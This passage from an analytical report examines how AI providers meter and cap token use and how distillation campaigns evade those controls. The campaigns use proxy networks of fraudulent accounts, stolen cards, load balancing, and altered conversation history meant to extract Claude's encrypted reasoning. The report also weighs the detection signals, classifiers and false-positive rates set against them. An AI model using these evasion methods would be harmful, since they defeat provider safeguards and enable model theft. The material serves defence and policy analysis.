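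Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These models had become bigger and wrote more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of puzzles.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. It covers list prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models hardly changed, but new, more capable models entered at similar prices. Half of the fall occurred in two months of 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

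Part of the gap between Zhu and the other studies arises because Zhu follows the whole market. But even the price of the cheapest model at a given level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level, so the later period or the different price sources must also contribute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found similar rates within groups of models. Prices fell by 47% a year in the economy group (halving in 1.10 years) and 36% a year in the middle group (halving in 1.55 years).

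The evidence on the price of a completed task is mixed. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling by a factor of 13 a year, and Zhu describes the estimate as the cost of completing tasks since 2023. Zhu's own data don't establish that the price per task fell, but they are weak evidence because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that marked the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data, so they can't refute its figure.

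| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI | A completed task | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Du | A token within a group of models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
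| Zhu | A token at constant capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Estimating future chip counts requires a rate of efficiency improvement that excludes the effects of profit margins and hardware prices. Gundlach and colleagues come closest to providing one. They looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can serve them, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that takes 55 chips now would take 18 of the same chips in a year and six in two years. The estimate is for reaching a fixed benchmark score, so part of the gain may come from models writing fewer tokens.

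### What a trillion tokens looks like with a cheaper model

Generating a trillion output tokens in a month with V4.1-Flash takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 43% of what R1 needs. If the number of chips fell in proportion, 24 B200s would be enough instead of 55. Scaling by total parameters gives 45 chips, because V4.1-Flash has 82% as many parameters as R1. The higher figure is probably more realistic, since chips fetch nearly all the parameters when processing a large batch, and gpt-oss-120B, a far smaller model than R1, ran less than twice as fast.

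At the prices and power figures used for R1, 24 to 45 chips would rent for $147,000 to $275,000 and draw 50 to 95 kilowatts. A compute provider that reviewed every tenant renting 50 or more of these chips would review the tenant running R1 but not one producing the same volume with V4.1-Flash.

The difference should be larger with long prompts. At eight input tokens per output token, the parameter rule gives 666 billion operations for R1 to process each output token and its share of the input, while V4.1-Flash needs 160 billion. If the number of chips scaled with the number of operations, V4.1-Flash would need about 70 GB300s for such traffic, compared with 281 for R1.

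A fixed limit on chip-hours allows more AI generation whenever a new design produces more output per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. By that estimate, each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

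Shorter answers reduce a model provider's token count, but cheaper chips don't affect it. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post summarising Epoch AI's work, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens at high effort and got about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with 5 million. This is a second-hand account of one test, but if the ratio held for other work, a job that once took a trillion tokens would take 116 billion, and an alarm set at a trillion would no longer go off.

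Agents raise the token count because they resend text over many turns, 20 to 100 per task according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. At the token shares in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a trillion output tokens would come with 27 to 39 trillion input tokens. A provider that counts all tokens would see a very large customer, but it would also have many more customers like that, because ordinary businesses use agents too. A customer with a trillion tokens a month fell from 0.2% of Google's traffic to 0.03% as Google's total volume grew over the year to May 2026.

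Cheaper model designs and hardware help a deployer most when it doesn't need the best model. A spam operation satisfied with the writing of a 2024 model can produce the same messages with fewer chips every year. A deployer that always needs the best available answers has to keep up with the newest models and their long reasoning, and the cost of a benchmark run on the best models was rising at least threefold a year.

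## Metering and capping use at the model provider

A model provider's software counts the tokens in every request, so the provider doesn't need to estimate a customer's volume from chip-hours. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found such counts at all four. The same software can reject a request when a customer has used too much.

### What a provider records and how long it keeps it

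Anthropic returns a usage record with each Claude response that separately counts new input tokens, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from the cache, and output tokens, including how many of those were hidden reasoning. The record for one step of a coding agent might show 1,400 new input tokens, 138,600 tokens read from the cache, and 1,000 output tokens, of which 700 were reasoning. OpenAI also reports reasoning tokens, but it shows customers only summaries of the reasoning, so customers pay for tokens they can't count themselves.

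Each request carries a key that identifies the account, so the provider can total usage by customer. Providers also record a region for each request. Ansari points out that the region shows where the provider admitted and routed the request but doesn't prove which machine ran it.

*Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes how OpenAI counts usage of its coding agent, Codex, and its video generator, Sora. The system keeps three linked records: what the user did, what OpenAI charged for it, and how the user's balance changed. Each event has a fixed identifier, so processing it again can't charge the user twice. OpenAI logs activity even when it is free. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company has good reason to keep accurate records because it bills from them.

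OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include the text of prompts and answers, for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. Customers can get approval to have their content left out of these logs, or sign up for zero data retention. Google keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days, or 60 days for some of the most capable models, including several of Anthropic's that it resells. For such resold models, Google can also log full requests and answers in a database that the customer owns.

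Privacy probably explains these short periods. Customers send contracts, medical notes and unreleased code, and a hacker could steal any copy the provider keeps, or a court could demand it. Storage costs can't be the reason, because at about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up four terabytes, which fit on one hard disk.

A provider that deletes prompts and outputs can still enforce a cap, because a cap needs only token counts, which the provider has to keep at least long enough to bill. But it can't find out later what the tokens were for. Suppose a rival has been copying a model for six months when someone at the provider becomes suspicious. Investigators could read the last month of prompts if the provider kept 30-day logs, but none if it had zero retention, and token counts alone look the same for distillation as for translating a large archive. The provider could still screen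 requests as they arrive, but it would have to know in advance what to look for.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic's *Rate limits* states that its API enforces limits with the token-bucket algorithm. For each limit, the software keeps a balance, which refills at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum, the capacity of the bucket. A request draws down the balance by the amount it uses. If the balance is too low, the software refuses the request. Over any period, a customer can use at most

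capacity + refill rate × length of the period.

In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. Morph's *Claude rate limits* (2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that the token bucket's capacity equals the limit for one minute. The bucket for input tokens would then hold 30,000 and refill at 500 a second.

If a program sends 20 requests of 2,000 tokens each at once when the bucket is full, the first 15 empty it. The provider rejects the other five with error 429, the standard web code for too many requests, and usually states how many seconds to wait. The bucket regains 2,000 tokens every four seconds, so if the program then sends one request every four seconds, the last of the five gets through 20 seconds after the burst. Under a simpler scheme that resets the count once a minute, all five might have to wait most of a minute.

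A customer who starts with a full bucket can use 60,000 tokens in the first minute, twice the nominal limit. Over 30 days, this adds only 30,000 tokens to about 1.3 billion. The bursts may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second.

Output is harder to meter because nobody knows the length of an answer until the model finishes it. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes counting each request as the larger of an estimate based on the prompt's length and the maximum answer length the customer has set. A customer who allows 10,000 tokens and gets 500 back has still used 10,000 tokens of the limit.

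Programs that hit a limit should wait longer after each failed attempt and add a small random delay, so that they don't all retry at the same moment. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so resending a request repeatedly prolongs the wait.

Both companies also limit how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI says customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. The limit protects the servers from sudden surges but barely slows a job that runs for a month.

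### What to count, over what period and for whom

Requests are the easiest thing to count, and a cap on them quickly stops a program stuck in a loop. But requests vary widely in size. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum answer length of 128,000 tokens for the company's most capable model. At the top tier's limit of 15,000 requests a minute, a customer could in theory generate 1.9 billion output tokens a minute. OpenAI even advises customers who reach the request limit to put several tasks into each request.

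Tokens are a better measure of the work, though some take much more computation to process than others. Anthropic doesn't count input read from the cache toward its main limits, so a customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can process ten million if 80% of them come from the cache. That makes sense for managing capacity, but the number of output tokens matters most for detecting distillation.

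A provider can also cap the number of jobs that a customer has waiting or running at once. This kind of cap suits long jobs and keeps one customer from taking up all the machines, but it doesn't limit how much the customer generates in a month, which depends on how fast the jobs finish. A spending cap does limit the monthly total, and prices roughly reflect how much work each kind of token takes. But as prices fall, the same cap allows more tokens. A cap of $200,000 allows four billion output tokens at $50 per million and a trillion at 20 cents per million.

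Providers cap use over several periods at once because no single period works well alone. Per-minute caps prevent overload but let a program run at the maximum rate day and night. Monthly caps prevent that but still allow a burst on the first day, and they can shut out an honest customer for weeks. For example, a company that reaches Anthropic's monthly cap on the tenth has to wait until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

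A provider also has to choose whose usage to count towards a cap. A cap per key limits the damage if someone steals the key, but a customer can usually create more keys. Anthropic and OpenAI apply their main limits to the organisation that holds the account. This combines the usage of everyone who uses that organisation's product, and the provider may not be able to tell one heavy user from a thousand light ones. OpenAI advises its customers to set limits for their own users and to consider reviewing anyone who exceeds them. It also suggests reserving automated social media posting for trusted customers.

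One customer can also evade a cap by registering several organisations. Capping each payment method makes this harder, although people can hold several cards and colleagues may share one. A cap per verified person would be the hardest to evade but also the most intrusive, since it may require identity documents or biometric data. According to Ansari, Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect both in certain circumstances.

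### Published limits and the trillion-token month

The table shows the standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. The last column assumes 30 days of continuous output at the token limit, with no spending cap. OpenAI has one limit for input and output tokens combined, so its figures also assume very short prompts.

| Tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly spending cap | Output in 30 days |
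|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 | 17 billion |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 | 43 billion |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 | 86 billion |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 | 43 billion |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 | 173 billion |
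| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 | 1.7 trillion |

Generating a trillion tokens in a month requires about 23 million output tokens a minute. OpenAI's top tier allows that rate, and an organisation reaches it automatically after buying $500 in credits. For Luna, a smaller model, the same tier allows 180 million tokens a minute, enough to reach a trillion in under four days.

The spending cap stops the job much sooner. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so a customer generating 23 million tokens a minute would reach the $200,000 cap in less than three hours. By then the customer would have generated 0.4% of the trillion tokens. The whole job would cost $50 million, about 150 times the rent for running DeepSeek-R1, so anyone who cares only about volume has a strong reason to rent chips instead.

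At Anthropic, the rate limit for Opus 5.5 alone would hold a customer to about 90 billion output tokens a month, or 9% of a trillion. But most models have their own limits, and a customer who used all ten standard limits in the Scale tier in full could produce 17.6 million output tokens a minute, or 760 billion a month. The $200,000 spending cap would stop the customer before they reached that total, since it would cover that many tokens only at an average price of about 26 cents per million or less.

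The rate limits have risen quickly, especially for small customers. The programmer Willison, in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted in September 2025 that Anthropic's top tier allowed two million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute. By December 2026 the Start tier allowed the same for Opus 5.5. In the May 2026 snapshot, the lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and the highest allowed 4,000, which is now the Start limit. New organisations may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic doesn't publish. OpenAI's top limit of 40 million tokens a minute hasn't changed since September 2025, but customers can now qualify for it with $500 in payments. OpenAI's *Rate limits* still listed $1,000 in September 2026.

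### Contracts and batch queues

Customers who need higher limits can negotiate. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spending cap, and customers arrange their limits with an account team. OpenAI sells reserved capacity to large customers. A contract removes the obstacle to using a trillion tokens, but the provider's staff also talk to the buyer and learn who will pay. They may ask what the tokens are for, though the published terms for these tiers don't require them to.

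A batch queue has a different kind of limit. The customer submits many requests together, and the provider processes them when it has spare capacity. OpenAI charges half price for this, which would bring the cost of the trillion tokens down to $25 million. Its queue limit counts only input tokens, from the time the customer submits them. At the top tier, up to 15 billion can wait at once for GPT-6 Astra. If each request had 1,000 input tokens and produced 10,000 output tokens, one full queue would yield 150 billion output tokens, and seven would yield more than a trillion.

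Anthropic instead limits the number of waiting requests, to 500,000 in the Scale tier. If each request produces 10,000 output tokens, a full queue yields five billion tokens. To generate one trillion tokens in a month, the customer would have to fill the queue 200 times, or once every 3.6 hours. Neither company publishes how quickly it would process queues of this size. For a single account without a contract, the spending cap remains the main obstacle at both companies.

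### Weekly limits for Claude Code

Subscriptions pose a different problem because customers pay a flat fee however much they use. Some subscribers kept Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is included in such subscriptions, running around the clock. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits, explaining that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The figure is presumably in dollars, which would make it at least about a hundred times the monthly fee.

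Anthropic's weekly limits took effect on August 28, 2025, alongside an existing limit that reset every five hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) describes one weekly cap for all models and another for Claude Opus 4, the most expensive model. Anthropic cited abuses that included account sharing. In an email to customers, printed in Stark Insider's *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude, cites abuses* (2025), the company told most subscribers to the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the cheaper Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach the Sonnet limit only by running more than one session at once.

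Anthropic estimated that the caps would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Many developers still objected, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports complaints that the company was punishing many people for the actions of a few. The 5% estimate was based on usage at the time, and habits changed as coding agents improved. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, a personal chronology by pforret, lists further complaints in January 2026, after a holiday promotion that had doubled the limits ended. Some developers claimed to have about 60% less capacity than before the holidays, while Anthropic called the change a return to normal.

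Since then Anthropic has mostly loosened the caps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 6, 2026 | Five-hour limits for Claude Code double |
| May 13 to August 19, 2026 | Weekly limits for Claude Code are temporarily 50% higher |
| September 14, 2026 | Weekly limits for Claude Code rise permanently by 25% |
| Around October 30, 2026 | Verified subscribers to the $200 plan no longer have a five-hour limit |

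The May 6 change followed a deal with SpaceX for more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026). Anthropic also stopped lowering limits during busy hours. The later changes appear in Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

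The weekly cap remains. The $200 plan's cap is ten times that of the basic paid plan, and Fable, a more capable model, has its own weekly limit. The verification that lifts the five-hour limit is fairly light. It relies on account and payment history, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026). Old accounts therefore pass more easily than new ones, which might slow someone who opens accounts in bulk, but the check doesn't establish who is using the account.

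OpenAI has also relaxed its usage limits. In July 2026 it removed the five-hour windows for GPT-5.6, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports that the company also dropped limits on text-only prompts for free accounts and its cheap Go plan, but kept limits on images and voice.

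### What providers gain by selling more

A provider wants to cap its heaviest users if they pay a flat fee, because it loses money on them, but wants to raise their caps if they pay by the token, because they bring in the most revenue. Anthropic's email reflected this difference, since subscribers who reached the weekly limit could buy more at API prices. A customer who wants a trillion tokens will almost certainly be paying by the token.

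Cohen is open about the commercial aim of OpenAI's metering system. When a user of Codex or Sora reaches a limit, the system checks whether the user has paid credits and, if so, uses them so that work isn't interrupted. Because balances update with a slight delay, users can sometimes overspend their credits, and OpenAI refunds the excess. This is reasonable for paying customers, but a cap meant to prevent harm would have to stop users at the limit.

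The providers list misuse among their reasons for limits. OpenAI's example is an attacker who floods the API to disrupt the service, which threatens its servers rather than anyone who receives the output. Anthropic says that low starting limits for new organisations help prevent fraud and abuse. Providers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation. They have much less reason to turn away a spam operation that pays its bills, unless it damages their reputation or breaks the law.

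As a technical matter, these controls would work well for limiting one honest account. The provider can stop the account within seconds, and Ansari notes that changing a quota requires no new infrastructure. A regulator could use the same controls by ordering providers to review every account above some volume. The review would have to cover negotiated contracts and batch queues as well as the published tiers, because a customer of that size would rarely be on a standard plan.

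## Finding one customer behind many accounts

A cap on each account does little to limit a customer who controls thousands of accounts. The best-documented examples are distillation campaigns against American model providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one prompt and its answer.

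| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic says it made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
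| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the firm's public product plans |

These figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, an average of 690 per account. Anthropic's lowest tier in May 2026 allowed 50 requests a minute, so an account could send 690 in 14 minutes. Spread over a month, they come to 23 a day, which an office worker could easily reach. Any per-account limit low enough to catch the average account would also stop many ordinary users.

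The number of exchanges per account varied around this average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies about 4,000 to 17,000 exchanges per account. Even 17,000 exchanges would take less than six hours at 50 a minute.

A trillion output tokens in a month, split evenly among 24,000 accounts, would be 42 million tokens each, or under 1,000 a minute. Anthropic's Start tier allows 400,000 a minute for Opus 5.5. Spending caps are a bigger obstacle. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, each account would spend about $2,100. That is more than OpenAI's lowest tier allows but less than half the cap on the next tier. With 100,000 accounts, each would spend $500, which is within the lowest tier's cap.

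The campaigns Anthropic described were probably smaller than that. If each exchange produced between 1,000 and 10,000 output tokens, the three campaigns together generated 17 to 166 billion tokens. Even if Anthropic had linked every account correctly, the combined volume would have looked like that of a large business customer. Investigators therefore need evidence of what the accounts are doing as well as that they belong to the same customer.

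American officials have made wider accusations. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies in April that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three firms in the table, and alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

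### Resellers and proxy networks

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through commercial proxy services. A proxy service holds many accounts and forwards its customers' requests through them. The model provider sees the service's accounts and network addresses but may never see the customer's name. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

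By October, Anthropic was describing networks with hundreds of thousands of accounts, some opened with false identities and stolen payment methods, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Stolen cards shift the cost to someone else. Another way to save money is to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. A flat-fee plan can yield far more usage than the same money would buy through the API, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

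The same networks sell access to people in places where Claude isn't available, many of whom presumably want help with ordinary work. Anthropic says the operators mix this traffic with distillation requests to make detection harder. A provider that links 20,000 accounts has therefore found a reseller, but it still has to work out which of the reseller's customers are copying the model. Banning the whole network would also cut off the other customers, though they were breaking the provider's regional rules too.

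Sometimes the person who wrote a prompt doesn't know which model received it. CNN Chile reports a case described by Anthropic in which requests to Moonshot's Kimi models were secretly forwarded to Claude. One of the users, whom Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted to analyse video surveillance of a particular person. Tracing such a request to its source takes at least three steps: from the account to whoever controls it, from there to Moonshot, and from Moonshot to its user.

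Distillers also spread their requests over several companies. They can reach Claude through Anthropic's API, through large cloud providers that resell it, or through aggregators, which offer many developers' models behind one interface. The agencies warn that aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. Each company then sees only part of the traffic, and the model's developer may know which aggregator sent a request but not which user it came from.

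### Signals that link accounts

A provider can link accounts by details that unrelated customers rarely share, such as a payment card, a network address, or technical details of the software that sends the requests. It can then add up the usage of each linked group, so that 24,000 small customers are counted as one or a few large ones.

False links are a serious problem at this scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If only one pair in a billion matched by coincidence, there would still be 500 false links. A shared university network or company card could also join many honest accounts into a single group. It is safer to require several kinds of evidence before treating accounts as one customer.

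Timing is one kind of evidence that accounts share a controller. Anthropic observed synchronised traffic across the DeepSeek accounts, along with identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. It suspected load balancing, in which software spreads requests over many accounts so that none is overloaded. Independent customers start work, take breaks and run out of quota at different times, whereas traffic from accounts under one controller tends to rise and fall together. These accounts may also change models together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

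The prompts provide more specific evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any consultant might write that, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A software company may also send one instruction thousands of times because its product adds it to each user's question, but normally from its own account.

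Some signs appear within a single account. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the joint advisory:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
- a new subscription that reaches its maximum usage almost at once
- usage out of proportion to the type of subscription
- sudden changes in the data that identify a user

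All of these signals can have innocent explanations. A programmer may leave an agent running overnight, and a firm may subscribe because it has a large job waiting. Such explanations become much less likely when thousands of accounts do the same thing in the same week and also share payment details. An operator who knows the signals can make accounts look less alike, but giving thousands of accounts separate cards, addresses and habits takes money and effort.

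### Sharing evidence and altering answers

A campaign split among four providers might be too small on each one for any of them to notice. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore urge model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare evidence. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest sharing network addresses, web domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Companies can share these without handing over customers' prompts, which should make the sharing easier to reconcile with privacy. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities in February, and said industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

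A shared list also spreads one provider's mistakes to the others. If a provider wrongly lists a university's address, students there could lose access to several services at once, and none of the other companies would have seen the original evidence.

The agencies also recommend altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A provider could limit how deeply the model reasons, vary its style, have it reach correct answers by inconsistent reasoning, or switch the account to a weaker model without notice. Training on such answers should produce a worse copy, whereas blocking the account outright would alert the distiller that it needs another one.

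If a provider flags an honest customer by mistake, secretly giving them a weaker model harms them more than blocking them. A developer who gets an error message can complain or go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a weaker model may ship poor code or publish a benchmark result that doesn't measure the model they paid for. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but everyone else would remain uninformed.

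Distillers may be better at noticing the change than honest customers. The advisory describes operators who test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. An ordinary business has no such system. The agencies reserve some measures for confirmed cases, but their summary recommends subtle changes when distillation is only suspected, which is when errors are most likely.

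Differential privacy, another option in the advisory, adds controlled random noise to outputs so that they reveal less about the model. The provider doesn't need to identify anyone to use it. But every customer gets the noisier answers, which become less accurate as the protection increases.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect transcripts of Claude's reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. These transcripts are especially valuable to distillers because a model in training learns more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone.

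Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks that the customer can't read. The customer sends them back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier thoughts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers were altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal what the blocks contained. The API now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. For Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, this check applies to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic found most of the abuse among new accounts. For the more recent Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

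On some models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use the block. Accounts within one company's cloud organisation count as linked. This makes replacing a banned account less useful, because the new account can't continue from reasoning that the old one collected.

Legitimate developers also have to adapt. Many programs shorten old parts of a long conversation to save money, or change the available tools halfway through, and either change can trigger the error. A developer can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude then continues without it and may need many more output tokens.

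The company also uses a two-stage classifier, a pair of models that detect attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the general design, which the company developed to block harmful requests. A fast classifier checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself. For example, if it passed on 5% of honest requests and the second stage wrongly blocked 2% of those, the system would block 0.1% of honest requests.

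Customers who keep sending blocked requests face lower usage caps or bans. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in less than two hours. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it considers the classifier accurate enough. One laboratory had tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and such testing would be very cheap if refusals were free.

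Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At the same level of effort, a reasoning data set that once took a month to collect would take between ten months and about eight years. Distillers can still collect final answers, and the figure doesn't measure how much less useful those are for training than reasoning.

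Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects, so its count would fall if some distillers found a method it misses, even though extraction continued. Others may have moved elsewhere. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and to one from another company. Anthropic calls the evidence early, expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and says it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences.

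The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, a total in the same range as the trillion-token month. But most of those tokens may have been input. At the token shares given earlier for coding agents, two trillion tokens of traffic would include only about 50 to 72 billion tokens of output.

### What a false positive rate of 0.1% means

Reuters quotes Anthropic as giving a false positive rate below 0.1%, but doesn't specify whether this is a share of requests or of accounts. CNN Chile paraphrases the company as saying that its filters may block under 0.1% of legitimate requests. The rate is therefore most likely per request, so a customer who sends many legitimate requests could still have some blocked.

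How many of the blocked requests are honest depends on how common distillation is:

honest share of blocks = honest requests × false positive rate ÷ all blocked requests.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and its classifier blocks 90% of extraction attempts and 0.1% of honest requests.

| Extraction attempts among all requests | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of blocks |
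|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 92% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. If it deters most distillers, nearly all the requests it still blocks will come from honest customers.

A wrongful ban harms an honest customer more than a wrongly blocked request does. If wrongful blocks occurred at random, an honest account that sent *n* requests would have a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one. For 690 requests, the average in the February campaigns, that chance is 50%. A provider that banned accounts after one block would therefore ban about half of the honest customers who sent that many requests. If it instead banned accounts after ten blocks, it would almost never ban an honest account of this size, but it would still catch an account that sent 690 extraction attempts, which would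 receive about 620 blocks.

Honest customers whose work resembles distillation will trigger the classifier repeatedly, so its errors aren't random in practice. For example, a tutoring company wants to see each step of a solution, and a researcher may compare how different models reason. Counting blocked requests does little to protect these customers from being mistaken for distillers, so someone has to look at what they are doing.

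*Anthropic начала массово блокировать*, a Russian news story, describes a possible example.

*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports that Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was generating training examples with an open-weight model and using Claude to submit the jobs and analyse the results. He says that Anthropic's system then classified him as a competitor, ended his sessions and moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. Anthropic had not commented, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was an error or what triggered the restrictions.

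Neither Reuters nor CNN Chile gives a rate for wrongful bans, which would be more useful to honest customers than the rate for blocked requests. The charge for blocked requests matters less. If blocks were spread evenly and Anthropic charged full price for them, a customer spending $200,000 a month would pay at most about $200 for wrongly blocked requests.

### How strong the evidence is

Almost all the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. It also cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the customer records behind that judgement. It also says partners confirmed some of the activity, but doesn't name them.

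The accused companies have provided little information. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters in October. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may have legal reasons not to reply.

The joint advisory gives the accusations official support, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records. Some of its details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those models came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without any fraudulent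 accounts.

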